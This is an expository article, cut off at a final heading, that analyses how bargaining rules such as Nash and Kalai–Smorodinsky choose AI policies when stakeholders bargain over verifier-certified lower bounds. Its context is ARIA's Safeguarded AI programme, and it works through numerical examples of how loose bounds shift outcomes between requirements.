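# Bargaining over verifier-certified bounds instead of true satisfaction probabilities

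## What verifiers certify and how stakeholders would bargain over it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give an AI system a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, such as a proved limit on the probability that it causes a certain kind of harm. People affected by the same system often want different things guaranteed. The company running an electricity grid may worry most about damage to its lines, while a patients' group worries about hospitals losing power, and the best way to control the grid for one may be worse for the other. The stakeholders could settle this conflict by bargaining over the system's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Each policy gets a score for each stakeholder, and the obvious score is the probability that the policy satisfies that stakeholder's safety requirement.

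Usually nobody knows that probability exactly. A verifier, the program that produces the guarantee, can often prove only a lower bound on it. The bound may be just below the true probability for one requirement and far below it for another, so bargaining over the bounds can lead to a different policy from bargaining over the true probabilities. No published work appears to treat this problem directly, so much of the argument about it rests on related results in verification, bargaining theory and decision theory, along with arithmetic based only on the definitions.

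### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework, in which a guarantee needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against both and produces a certificate that others can audit. For a self-driving car, the world model would include the scenarios the car can meet and how other road users behave, and the specification would contain rules about driving lawfully and not hurting anyone.

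The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of extending it to the real world. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 0.905. Stakeholders would have to agree on a world model before they could bargain, and the *true satisfaction probability*, p, is the probability of satisfying the specification under that agreed model.

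Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches for inputs that break the system. At Levels 6 and 7, the verifier's estimation method would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the method has covered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is no higher than the number it reports, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

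To someone about to bargain, a Level 6 estimate of 0.93 and a Level 9 bound of 0.93 are very different things. The estimate may be too high or too low, and nobody can tell by how much when the program stops. The bound may be too low but cannot be too high. (Sound bounds usually concern failure, but the conversion is trivial: if failure has probability at most 0.07, satisfaction has probability at least 0.93.)

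The proved number is the *certified lower bound*, written l. Some verifiers also prove an upper bound u, which gives a *certified interval* [l, u]; otherwise u is 1. The *gap* is p − l. Before a verifier has proved anything, l is 0, a *vacuous bound* that holds for every policy and so gives no information about any of them. A Level 6 estimate, however good, still leaves the stakeholders with a vacuous bound.

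### Where bargaining enters

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, which stakeholders should ideally set through collective deliberation. The explicit proposal that they bargain comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check what another AI system would do against a formal model and let it operate only within agreed limits.

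In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) asks one group of researchers to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML", meaning rules for trading off several goals when developers train a system that a verifier can certify. This work is to use the safety guarantees that the programme's machine-learning side computes. Bargaining was therefore meant to draw on certified numbers, but Dalrymple does not specify whether a bargaining rule should use the certified bound itself as a policy's score.

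Those guarantees can be two-sided. Dalrymple describes a typical one as a claim that if some condition holds at one time, the probability that another condition holds later is within a certain range. They can also be weaker than proofs. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme from sound bounds to Levels 7 to 9, which allows estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided they incorporate adversarial training. Stakeholders could then have a proved bound for one requirement and an estimate for another.

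In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for this social side of the programme, to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. It listed as an open problem which bargaining solutions or voting mechanisms best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances. ARIA suggested methods that explore the Pareto frontier and then, within a reasonable number of iterations, find the policy that satisfies a bargaining solution. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be improved for one stakeholder without becoming worse for another. ARIA had in mind offline multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies for several goals from recorded data.

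That kind of training scores policies by estimates, and any certificates come from a separate step. The frontier that a learning algorithm explores may therefore differ from the *certified frontier*, the best combinations of certified lower bounds that the available policies achieve.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning effort in November 2025. Frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default. Nora Ammann later took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first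 application. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still advertised open funding for cybersecurity in September 2026.

After the cut, Ammann still wants quantitative bargaining solutions, now including cases where information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain. This uncertainty concerns what stakeholders want. The new thesis does not connect bargaining with the separate problem of uncertainty about how well a policy serves them. The team that would have computed the guarantees for stakeholders to bargain over was never formed.

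Of the six teams listed on the social side of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Markus Brill's is the closest to the subject and works on aggregating safety preferences. ARIA planned to notify applicants in February 2025, so a full 18-month grant would have ended around autumn 2026 unless the agency extended it. The team's recent work uses an approach other than bargaining. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), an ARIA-supported paper that Brill co-wrote, studies which options a society should consent to. Each voter reports a utility for every option and a threshold for what is acceptable. The output is a set of options, which may be empty. One of the paper's rules lets a group with a fifth of the voters block an option if every member disapproves of it and the group jointly ranks it in the worst fifth of the options. A later procedure then chooses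 from the options that remain.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) deals with a similar task. Its stakeholders only accept or reject proposed deployments, which may be randomised, and an algorithm searches for one that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. Both papers are about which policies people can tolerate, so a bargaining rule is still needed to choose when several pass. Dong and colleagues also take each voter's utilities as exact numbers, so their method can't handle intervals without modification.

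### Four bargaining rules

A policy gives two parties scores s₁ and s₂. A score might be the true probability p, the lower bound l or some other number, and the bargaining rules work the same way on any of them. If the parties fail to agree, the outcome is the *fallback* (the disagreement point in bargaining theory), which gives them d₁ and d₂. The first party's gain is s₁ − d₁. The rules exclude any policy that gives either party less than its fallback score.

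- The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the policy with the largest product of gains, (s₁ − d₁) × (s₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from each party's largest possible gain, m₁ and m₂. It selects the best policy at which both get the same share of it, so that (s₁ − d₁)/m₁ = (s₂ − d₂)/m₂.
- The egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible: it maximises min(s₁ − d₁, s₂ − d₂).
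- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum s₁ + s₂. The fallback matters to it only for ruling policies out.

All four rules extend to more parties. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same answer if one party's scores and fallback are multiplied by a constant, because they don't compare the parties' gains directly. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare gains directly, so they treat a point of probability as worth the same to everyone.

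Bargaining theory normally works with utilities. If a party cares only about whether its requirement holds, and values success at 1 and failure at 0, its expected utility is exactly the satisfaction probability p. This assumption fails for a party that minds a week-long blackout more than an hour-long one. Such a party would need a graded requirement or several separate ones.

The fallback might be the existing controller, or something like the backup policy Dalrymple wants for when verification of the main policy fails. That backup gives up performance for stronger guarantees. Not deploying the AI system can be an awkward fallback, since a requirement like "the AI system harms nobody" then holds with probability 1. If the parties know the fallback's score only as an interval, they have to subtract the upper end of that interval from the policy's lower bound to get a certified gain.

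The rules usually allow lotteries, in which the parties agree to draw the policy at random with fixed odds before deployment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule may need a lottery to equalise the shares exactly. Nobody has to run the verifier again for each lottery, because averaging the policies' certified bounds with the same odds gives valid bounds for the lottery. If the draw picks policy A with probability q and policy B otherwise, the lottery's true satisfaction probability is q·p(A) + (1 − q)·p(B). Since l(A) ≤ p(A) and l(B) ≤ p(B), this is at least q·l(A) + (1 − q)·l(B). The same argument works for upper bounds.

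The averaged bound can be looser than necessary, though. Suppose the world model allows two possible worlds and assigns them no probabilities. Policy A satisfies a requirement with probability 0.4 in the first world and 0.8 in the second, and for policy B these probabilities are reversed. Each policy has a lower bound of 0.4, so an even lottery between them gets an averaged bound of 0.4. But the lottery satisfies the requirement with probability 0.6 in both worlds, and a verifier that examined the lottery directly could prove a bound of 0.6.

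### Why a certified interval is wide

Two intervals of the same width can have quite different causes, and what anyone can do about the width depends on the cause.

*Verifier slack* is the part that more computation or a better proof method could remove. Verifiers often save effort by replacing the exact set of things a system might do with a larger, simpler set that contains it, which makes the result sound but loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it bounds the answer between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. Branch-and-bound methods, which are on Dalrymple's list of useful certificates, refine their bounds in much the same way, which takes more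 computing time.

*Model ambiguity* is the part that remains because the world model allows several probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, since an accurate model of a person may be impossible to build in a form that people can inspect. Their world model can list possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them. Suppose a car satisfies its requirement with probability 0.95 if a pedestrian waits and 0.70 if the pedestrian runs. The right answer is the whole interval [0.70, 0.95], and more computation won't shrink it. If the modellers assign waiting a probability of 0.6, the interval becomes a single value, 0.85, but they need evidence for that probability, or at least the stakeholders' agreement to it.

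In this second case there is strictly no single p, only a range. If a verifier proved [0.62, 0.97] for the same car, the interval would be 0.35 wide, with 0.25 of that ambiguity and 0.10 slack. The split between the two depends on the agreed model. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of including too many possible effects, and a modeller who does this by using a coarse model adds ambiguity that a finer model would not have. Removing that ambiguity takes more modelling work, not just more computing time for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a single system to combine strong models of its engineering with weaker ones of its social surroundings. If so, bounds on requirements about people will tend to include more ambiguity than bounds on requirements about machinery.

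Sampling error arises when the verifier simulates the system many times and counts successes. After 10,000 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability within about 0.016 of the observed frequency, with 99% confidence. Quadrupling the number of runs halves this margin. Unlike a proof, such an interval can be wrong, and the risk adds up over a negotiation. Two policies and two requirements give four intervals, and the guarantee that all four hold drops to 96%. Dalrymple is willing to accept certificates of roughly this type, in which a checker confirms that the random numbers came from a public source and that the program followed its procedure. Sampling does not reduce ambiguity, because a simulation must assign a probability to everything it simulates.

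### Two policies and two requirements

A small invented example shows how the choice of policy can change. Two parties each have one requirement, they choose between two policies, and the fallback is (0, 0).

| | Party 1: true score | Party 1: certified interval | Party 2: true score | Party 2: certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | [0.79, 0.81] | 0.80 | [0.50, 0.90] |
| Policy B | 0.85 | [0.84, 0.86] | 0.65 | [0.60, 0.70] |

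In this example, each true score is a single number, and the intervals have width only because the verifier's bounds are loose. Party 1's requirement is easy to verify, with a gap of 0.01 between the bounds under either policy. Party 2's is harder to verify, especially under policy A, where the gap is 0.30, compared with 0.05 under policy B.

On the true scores, party 1 does slightly better under B and party 2 does much better under A. The Nash rule selects A because the product of the parties' scores is higher there (0.80 × 0.80 = 0.640) than under B (0.85 × 0.65 = 0.5525). On the certified lower bounds, it selects B, where the product is 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.504, compared with 0.79 × 0.50 = 0.395 under A. The other rules also switch from A to B.

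| Rule | Choice on true scores | Choice on certified lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | A (0.640 against 0.5525) | B (0.504 against 0.395) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Lottery: A with probability 0.76, B with 0.24 | B |
| Egalitarian | A (0.80 against 0.65) | B (0.60 against 0.50) |
| Utilitarian | A (1.60 against 1.50) | B (1.44 against 1.29) |

The four rules agree on B because its lower bounds beat A's for both parties, 0.84 to 0.79 for party 1 and 0.60 to 0.50 for party 2. A lottery that included A would only lower these bounds. Judged by lower bounds alone, both parties seem to prefer B and have nothing to bargain over. The full intervals are less misleading because, for party 2, A's interval contains all of B's, which leaves open which policy is better for it. Party 2 is actually better off with A, since the true probability that its requirement holds is 0.15 lower under B, while party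 1's is 0.05 higher.

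## Which requirements gain when certified bounds replace true probabilities

When certified lower bounds replace true probabilities, a policy's score is whatever the verifier can prove. This helps requirements that are easy to verify under some combinations of bargaining rule and gap between the bound and the true probability. Under others, it changes nothing or helps the requirement that is hard to verify. In the example with policies A and B, the party whose requirement was hard to verify lost out.

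### One exact requirement and one with a gap

Suppose the best available policies lie on the quarter circle p₁² + p₂² = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Party 1 does best at (1, 0) and party 2 at (0, 1). The fallback is (0, 0). The problem is symmetric, so all four rules select the same policy on true scores, at (0.707, 0.707).

Now let the verifier compute p₁ exactly, so that l₁ = p₁, while its bound on requirement 2 has one of three kinds of gap:

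- With a *proportional gap*, l₂ = 0.8 p₂.
- With a *constant gap*, l₂ = p₂ − 0.2, or 0 where p₂ is below 0.2.
- With a *ceiling*, l₂ = p₂ up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, however good the policy is.

Finding out which of these shapes real verifiers produce requires testing them. For each rule, the table gives the true probabilities (p₁, p₂) of the policy the parties end up with if they apply that rule to l₁ and l₂.

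| Rule | Proportional gap | Constant gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.651, 0.759) | (0.866, 0.500) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.674, 0.739) | (0.894, 0.447) |
| Egalitarian | (0.625, 0.781) | (0.600, 0.800) | (0.866, 0.500) |
| Utilitarian | (0.781, 0.625) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.866, 0.500) |

These figures are calculated from the definitions of the rules, not taken from a published source. Under the Nash rule with a constant gap, the parties maximise p₁ × (p₂ − 0.2) along the curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2p₂² − 0.2p₂ − 1 = 0, so p₂ = 0.759. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each party's certified gain is divided by its largest certified gain, which is 1 for party 1 and 0.8 for party 2. Setting the two ratios equal gives p₁ = (p₂ − 0.2)/0.8. Under the egalitarian rule, the certified gains themselves are equal, so p₁ = p₂ − 0.2.

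The easily verified requirement gains in five of the twelve cells, the other requirement gains in four, and there is no change in the other three. These counts are enough to refute the general claim, but they don't measure how often each result would occur in practice.

The egalitarian rule compares the levels of the certified gains. A proportional or constant gap understates requirement 2's gain, so the rule gives it more. The utilitarian rule depends on increments. With a proportional gap, an extra 0.01 of true probability adds 0.01 to requirement 1's score but only 0.008 to requirement 2's, so requirement 1 gets more. A constant gap doesn't change the increments, so the outcome stays the same. When the verifier certifies 80% of requirement 2's true probability, requirement 2 loses about 0.08 under the utilitarian rule and gains about 0.07 under the egalitarian one.

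The ceiling hurts requirement 2 under every rule, because improvements above 0.5 earn party 2 no credit and still leave party 1 worse off. But the egalitarian entry depends on a tie-break, because every policy between (0.866, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.866) has a smallest certified gain of exactly 0.5. The table uses a tie-break that favours the party with the higher certified score, which is party 1. A tie-break in favour of party 2 would need information about p₂ that the certificates don't contain.

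Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, requirement 2 ends up at 0.447, below the ceiling, where the verifier's bound is exact. Requirement 2 still loses because the ceiling cuts party 2's largest certified gain from 1 to 0.5, so 0.447 counts as 89% of the most party 2 could get.

The sizes of these shifts depend on the frontier. On the straight frontier p₁ + p₂ = 1, all policies tie under the utilitarian rule when it uses true scores, but a proportional gap of even 1% makes the rule select (1, 0).

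### The percentage condition for the Nash rule

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) recalls from work on dividing goods that if the parties switch from the Nash rule's outcome to any other, the winners' percentage gains add up to no more than the losers' percentage losses. A very small step from the Nash outcome along a smooth frontier reduces one party's gain by 1% for every 1% it adds to the other's.

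Let tᵢ be party i's true gain over the fallback and gᵢ its certified gain, and assume that gᵢ depends only on tᵢ. The elasticity eᵢ = (dgᵢ/dtᵢ) × (tᵢ/gᵢ) is the percentage by which gᵢ rises when tᵢ rises by 1%. Consider a small step from the Nash outcome for the true scores that raises t₁ by 1% and lowers t₂ by 1%. To a first approximation, this step leaves the product of the true gains unchanged and changes the product of the certified gains by e₁ − e₂ percent. If e₁ is larger, the step raises the certified product, so using certified scores moves the Nash outcome toward requirement 1. If e₂ is larger, the outcome moves toward requirement 2.

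The outcome moves toward the requirement whose certified gain rises by the larger percentage for each 1% rise in true gain. The argument establishes only the direction of the first step, but the final outcome lies in the same direction if the certified product has a single peak along the frontier. It has a single peak whenever the set of certified scores is convex.

In the example, e₁ is 1 because the verifier computes p₁ exactly. At the true Nash outcome, e₂ is also 1 with a proportional gap. With a constant gap, e₂ is 0.707/0.507, or about 1.39, because the same increment is a larger share of 0.507 than of 0.707. With a ceiling, e₂ is 0. These values match the Nash row of the table.

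The condition is simpler when only one requirement has a gap. That requirement gains if its gap grows by less than 1% for each 1% rise in true gain, and loses if the gap grows by more. A requirement with a large but constant gap therefore does better than one with a small gap that grows quickly as policies improve. With a constant gap of 0.5, the Nash outcome is (0.538, 0.843), which is even better for party 2 than the outcome with a gap of 0.2.

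A version of the condition already exists in the economics of bargaining. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, consider two people who split a fixed amount, and ask what happens if someone with a different utility function replaces one of them. Under the Nash rule, the newcomer gets a larger share than the person they replaced exactly when the newcomer's utility has a higher elasticity with respect to the share at the original agreement. Replacing a true score with a certified one doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the mathematical operation is the same, since a new function of the same underlying quantity goes into the product. The paper's lemma assumes smooth, strictly concave utilities, meaning that each extra bit of the share is worth less than the last. The derivation above needs smoothness only around the true Nash outcome, and all three example gaps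 are smooth there.

### Bounds that flatten out and bounds that start late

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a more risk-averse person is a weaker bargainer. One person is more risk-averse than another if their utility function is a concave transformation of the other's, so it flattens out as outcomes improve. For certified bounds, this suggests a rule of thumb that a requirement loses if its certified gain is zero when its true gain is zero and then flattens as the true gain grows, with the ceiling as an extreme case.

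Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is fragile. For any cutoff even slightly above the fallback, they prove that one person can be more risk-averse than another about every gamble among outcomes above the cutoff and still be the tougher bargainer against all opponents under both rules. The exceptions are all gambles involving the worst outcomes, those close to a breakdown of negotiations. Rausser and Simon also show that under the Nash rule, only attitudes to outcomes worse than the agreement matter.

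Verifiers could easily produce this exception. One example is the bound l₂ = p₂ − 0.2 − 0.1p₂² where that is positive, and 0 elsewhere. At the true Nash outcome e₂ is about 1.33, so requirement 2 gains. The bound flattens as policies get better, which on its own would hurt requirement 2, but this is outweighed by the bound staying at 0 until p₂ passes about 0.2. Predicting the effect on the Nash outcome therefore requires knowing how tight the verifier's bounds are for mediocre policies as well as good ones.

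Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party's share is its certified gain divided by its largest certified gain. A party therefore benefits from certified bounds when the verifier proves a smaller fraction of the true probability at the compromise than at the party's favourite policy, and loses when the fraction is larger at the compromise. With a constant gap, the verifier proves 72% of requirement 2's true probability at the compromise and 80% at party 2's favourite. This makes party 2's share look smaller than it is, so the rule gives it more. With the ceiling, the fractions are 71% and 50%, so party 2's share looks larger than it is and the rule gives it less.

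A proportional gap doesn't change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes because rescaling one party's scores doesn't affect either rule. Kıbrıs (2008) calls this property scale invariance in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of bargaining theory. A second verifier whose bound was half the first one's for every policy, l₂ = 0.5 × (p₂ − 0.2), would give the same outcomes under both rules.

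The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules usually give similar outcomes in the table. A 1982 theorem of Cao, described by Rachmilevitch, helps explain this. It places the Nash outcome between the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and that of a normalised utilitarian rule, which in its simplest form divides each party's gain by its largest possible gain and maximises the sum. In the constant-gap example, the normalised utilitarian outcome is (0.625, 0.781), and p₁ rises from 0.625 there to 0.651 under Nash and 0.674 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

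### What a good fallback changes

A fallback of (0, 0) simplifies the arithmetic but is unusual. If the parties are considering replacing an existing controller, that controller probably meets each requirement some of the time. Suppose party 2's fallback is 0.6, known exactly, and party 1's is still 0. With true scores, the Nash rule now selects (0.488, 0.873).

The proportional gap now changes the outcome. The parties maximise p₁ × (0.8p₂ − 0.6), which gives (0.394, 0.919). With the constant gap they get (0.355, 0.935). In both cases the party with the hard requirement gains, and by more than it did before. Party 2's true gain at the original outcome is only 0.273, and the constant gap of 0.2 removes most of it, so each 1% rise in the true gain raises the certified gain by about 3.7%. With the ceiling, no policy has a certified bound above 0.5, so none can beat the fallback and the parties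 reach no agreement.

Scale invariance doesn't preserve the outcome here because it holds only if the parties rescale the fallback along with the scores. The lecture notes *Bargaining* include the same condition for shifting scores by a constant. If the parties scored party 2's fallback at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, they would return to (0.488, 0.873). Shifting the scores and fallback together by 0.2 would likewise cancel the constant gap.

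The parties could treat both options evenly by using the verifier's lower bound for the fallback as well as for the policies. But the fallback could be much better than its lower bound, in which case a policy that seems to improve on it may be worse. A certified gain requires the fallback's upper bound, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling. For example, if the verifier could prove only that party 2's satisfaction probability under the fallback is at most 0.65, party 2's certified gain under a constant gap of 0.2 would be p₂ − 0.85.

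### When the bound is vacuous

If a verifier fails to prove anything about party 2's requirement, l₂ = 0 for every policy. With a fallback of 0, party 2's certified gain is then always 0, so every Nash product is 0 and all policies tie, including the worst ones. Standard bargaining theory excludes this case because it requires at least one outcome that beats the fallback for everybody, as Kıbrıs notes.

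The parties could treat a zero product as no agreement. They then couldn't agree on any policy until someone proved a nonzero bound for the requirement. If party 2's fallback is above 0, all four rules already have this effect, because they exclude policies that score below the fallback.

The other convention drops the requirement. Caragiannis and colleagues use it for dividing indivisible goods such as furniture, where it may be impossible to give everyone something they value. They find the largest group of people who can all get a positive value, maximise the product of that group's values, and leave everyone else with nothing. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) extends the convention to problems that restrict who can get what. Applied to the quarter circle, the convention drops requirement 2 and maximises p₁ alone, which gives (1, 0), so party 2's requirement never holds.

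Caragiannis and colleagues call the zero-product case "highly unlikely to appear in practice", and it does little harm in their setting. They prove that with n people, anyone their method leaves out places a positive value on at most n − 1 of the goods, so that person's low score reflects their own preferences. With certified bounds, a requirement could be dropped even though some policies satisfy it nearly always, because a vacuous bound reflects only what the verifier could prove.

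Dropping a requirement when its certified bound reaches zero also changes the outcome abruptly. If the verifier can prove only a thousandth of requirement 2's true probability, so that l₂ = 0.001p₂, the Nash rule still selects (0.707, 0.707), and the requirement keeps its full protection. If the verifier can prove nothing, the outcome is (1, 0), and requirement 2 has no protection.

Changing to another rule doesn't solve the problem. The utilitarian rule also selects (1, 0). Every policy has a smallest gain of 0, so the egalitarian rule depends on its tie-break, and a tie-break that favours the better-off party selects (1, 0) again. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is undefined here because it divides party 2's gain of 0 by that party's largest possible gain, which is also 0.

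A bound can also be vacuous for some policies and informative for others, for example because the verifier ran out of time on a complicated policy. The Nash rule then does not select that policy if any other policy has a positive product, whatever the true probabilities are.

### Bias between requirements and bias between policies

So far the certified bound has depended only on the true probability. If p₂ is higher under one policy than another, l₂ is at least as high. This is *bias between requirements*. It changes the rate at which the parties trade one requirement off against the other, but a party's certified scores never reverse the order of two policies. Every outcome in the table still lies on the true frontier, so any loss to one party comes with a gain to the other.

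In the example with policies A and B, party 2's certified scores ranked the policies in the wrong order because the gap between true and certified scores was 0.30 under A and 0.05 under B. This is *bias between policies*. The percentage condition doesn't apply here because no single function turns true scores into certified ones.

The switch to B was caused by the verifier's uneven gaps on requirement 2, rather than by the requirement's overall difficulty. If the verifier also leaves a gap of 0.30 under policy B, party 2's bound there falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The Nash products are then 0.79 × 0.50 = 0.395 for A and 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.294 for B, so the rule selects A, as it does on the true scores. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules also return to A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery that gives A a probability of 0.83, close to the 0.76 it gives A on the true scores. Party 2 therefore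 does better even though requirement 2 has become harder to verify overall.

Bias between policies can also make every requirement worse off. Suppose one policy satisfies each of two requirements with probability 0.90, but is so complicated that the verifier can only prove a lower bound of 0.50 for each. A simpler policy satisfies each with probability 0.60, and the verifier proves a bound of 0.59. All four rules choose the simpler policy when they use certified bounds, which lowers each requirement's true probability of being satisfied by 0.30.

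This kind of bias arises naturally when a method computes certified frontiers. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) studies models in which each action leads to various next states with probabilities known only to lie within given intervals. An imagined adversary picks the actual probabilities from these intervals as the system runs. A strategy guarantees a property at some level only if it reaches that level against every choice the adversary could make. The paper proves that finding a strategy with several such guarantees at once is PSPACE-hard, and so probably intractable in the worst case. It then gives an algorithm that approximates the frontier of achievable guarantees and applies it to two case studies.

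In these models, the width of an interval depends on the state and action, so strategies that rely on well-understood actions get tighter guarantees. In a small example from the paper, action a leads from the starting state to a state t with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and action b does so with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. If a party's requirement is to reach t in one step, the certified lower bound is 0.40 for b and 0.33 for a, although both intervals are centred on 1/2. Bargaining over lower bounds would favour b here because it is better understood.

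Here the gap between the certified bound and the true probability comes from ambiguity in the model. Guarantees for several properties can also be too pessimistic when taken together, because the adversary's worst choice for one property may differ from its worst choice for another. There may then be no single set of probabilities under which both parties' true scores are as low as their certified scores.

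Which party benefits from bias between policies depends on which policies the verifier handles well. If party 2 prefers the simple policies, this bias helps party 2, even if its requirement has wider intervals on average. Predicting who gains therefore requires knowing how the gap between the certified bound and the true probability varies, both with the true probability and from policy to policy, and not only that a requirement is hard to verify.

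### What theory says about uncertainty-averse bargainers

The closest general result on who gains is in Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*. In their model, bargainers divide one unit of a good without knowing which of several states of the world will occur. An agreement can depend on the state. For example, a union and an employer can tie wages to how the economy does.

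The bargainers are *uncertainty-averse*, meaning that they dislike not knowing the probabilities. Driesen and colleagues model this with Choquet expected utility, a theory in which a person's weights for events need not add up like probabilities. In the case they use for bargaining, each bargainer has a set of probability distributions over the states and values an agreement at its lowest expected utility over that set. A more uncertainty-averse bargainer has a larger set, and therefore values agreements the same or lower. A certified lower bound that allows for model ambiguity is calculated in the same way, as the lowest satisfaction probability over everything the world model permits.

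Driesen and colleagues first consider monotonic rules, under which no party loses when the set of possible agreements grows. They show that if one party becomes more uncertainty-averse, none of the others gains, and they may all lose. This is because the party's lower valuations shrink the set of achievable scores, and under a monotonic rule nobody's score rises when that set shrinks. Under mild extra conditions, the party that changed likes the new agreement at least as much as the old one when it applies its new, more cautious valuation to both. Driesen and colleagues explain that such a party needs more of the good to reach a given level of satisfaction, so it must receive more in the compromise.

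For risk aversion they get the opposite result, because a more risk-averse party makes concessions that help the others. A certified gap can resemble either attitude. When requirement 2's certified scores are rescaled so that the best one equals 1, a constant gap puts them below the true probabilities, like an uncertainty-averse person's valuations. A ceiling puts the rescaled scores above the true probabilities, like a risk-averse person's utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky row of the table follows this pattern, since requirement 2 gains with a constant gap and loses with a ceiling.

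The result can fail under the Nash rule, which isn't monotonic. In Driesen and colleagues' counterexample, two parties start at a Nash outcome of (5/8, 5/8). Party 1 then becomes more uncertainty-averse about one combination of states, which makes an agreement worth (3/4, 1/2) unavailable. The Nash outcome moves to (1/2, 3/4), so party 2 gains from party 1's caution. Party 1 would have been better off keeping the old agreement, which it still values at 9/16 after the change. Driesen and colleagues describe the overall effect of uncertainty aversion on the Nash rule as inconclusive, and the results in the Nash row of the table are also mixed.

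The result for uncertainty-averse bargainers does not always carry over to certified bounds, mainly because a verifier can lower the parties' largest possible gains. In the model behind that result, each party values getting the entire good in every state at 1, and uncertainty about the state can't lower that value because the outcome is the same in every state. Uncertainty aversion therefore never reduces anyone's largest possible gain, which makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule monotonic in that setting. The rule is not monotonic in general, and Kıbrıs traces this to its sensitivity to the parties' largest gains. The ceiling lowers those gains, and Party 1's probability then rises from 0.707 to 0.894 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, although it would not rise at all if the result carried over.

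Driesen and colleagues say that their setting could, with some modifications, extend from dividing a good to other sets of alternatives. Applying it to policies would require dropping the normalisation, because the verifier may not do equally well on each party's favourite policy. Their agreements can also give everything to party 1 in one state and to party 2 in another, which an AI system's policy can do only if the system finds out which state it is in. Their model also has no counterpart to verifier slack, since the bound from a loose proof need not equal the worst case over any set of plausible probabilities.

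The argument for the egalitarian rule seems to need none of this, but it relies on a version of the rule that gives every party exactly the same gain, even if one could have more without reducing the others' gains. Looser bounds of any kind shrink the set of certified scores, and Kıbrıs reports that this version is monotonic even when the largest gains change. Real parties would presumably take the extra gain. In the ceiling example, party 1 needs only 0.5 to match party 2's certified gain and gets 0.866. In the example with policies A and B, the smallest certified gain is 0.60, and party 1's certified score is 0.84. In both examples, party 1 ends up better off than it would on true scores because the verifier's bounds on party 2's requirement are loose.

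## The case for bargaining over certified lower bounds

Bargaining over certified lower bounds can shift protection from one requirement to another, but each party is sure to get at least the score it agreed to. If the parties choose policy B for its lower bounds of 0.84 and 0.60, the true probabilities can't be lower, and here they are 0.85 and 0.65. When bargaining over estimates instead, a party may accept a policy for its score of 0.90 and end up with a true probability of 0.50.

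The parties also don't have to trust each other's experts, because anyone can check a proof, whereas an estimate depends on the judgement of whoever made it. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) develops and implements certificates for claims that a system can meet several probabilistic requirements at once. A party can check such a certificate without relying on the software that produced it.

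Choosing the policy that is best on the lower bounds also gives the parties the best worst case. If the bounds are all they know, the worst that can happen under any policy is that every true probability equals its bound.

### How much the parties can lose

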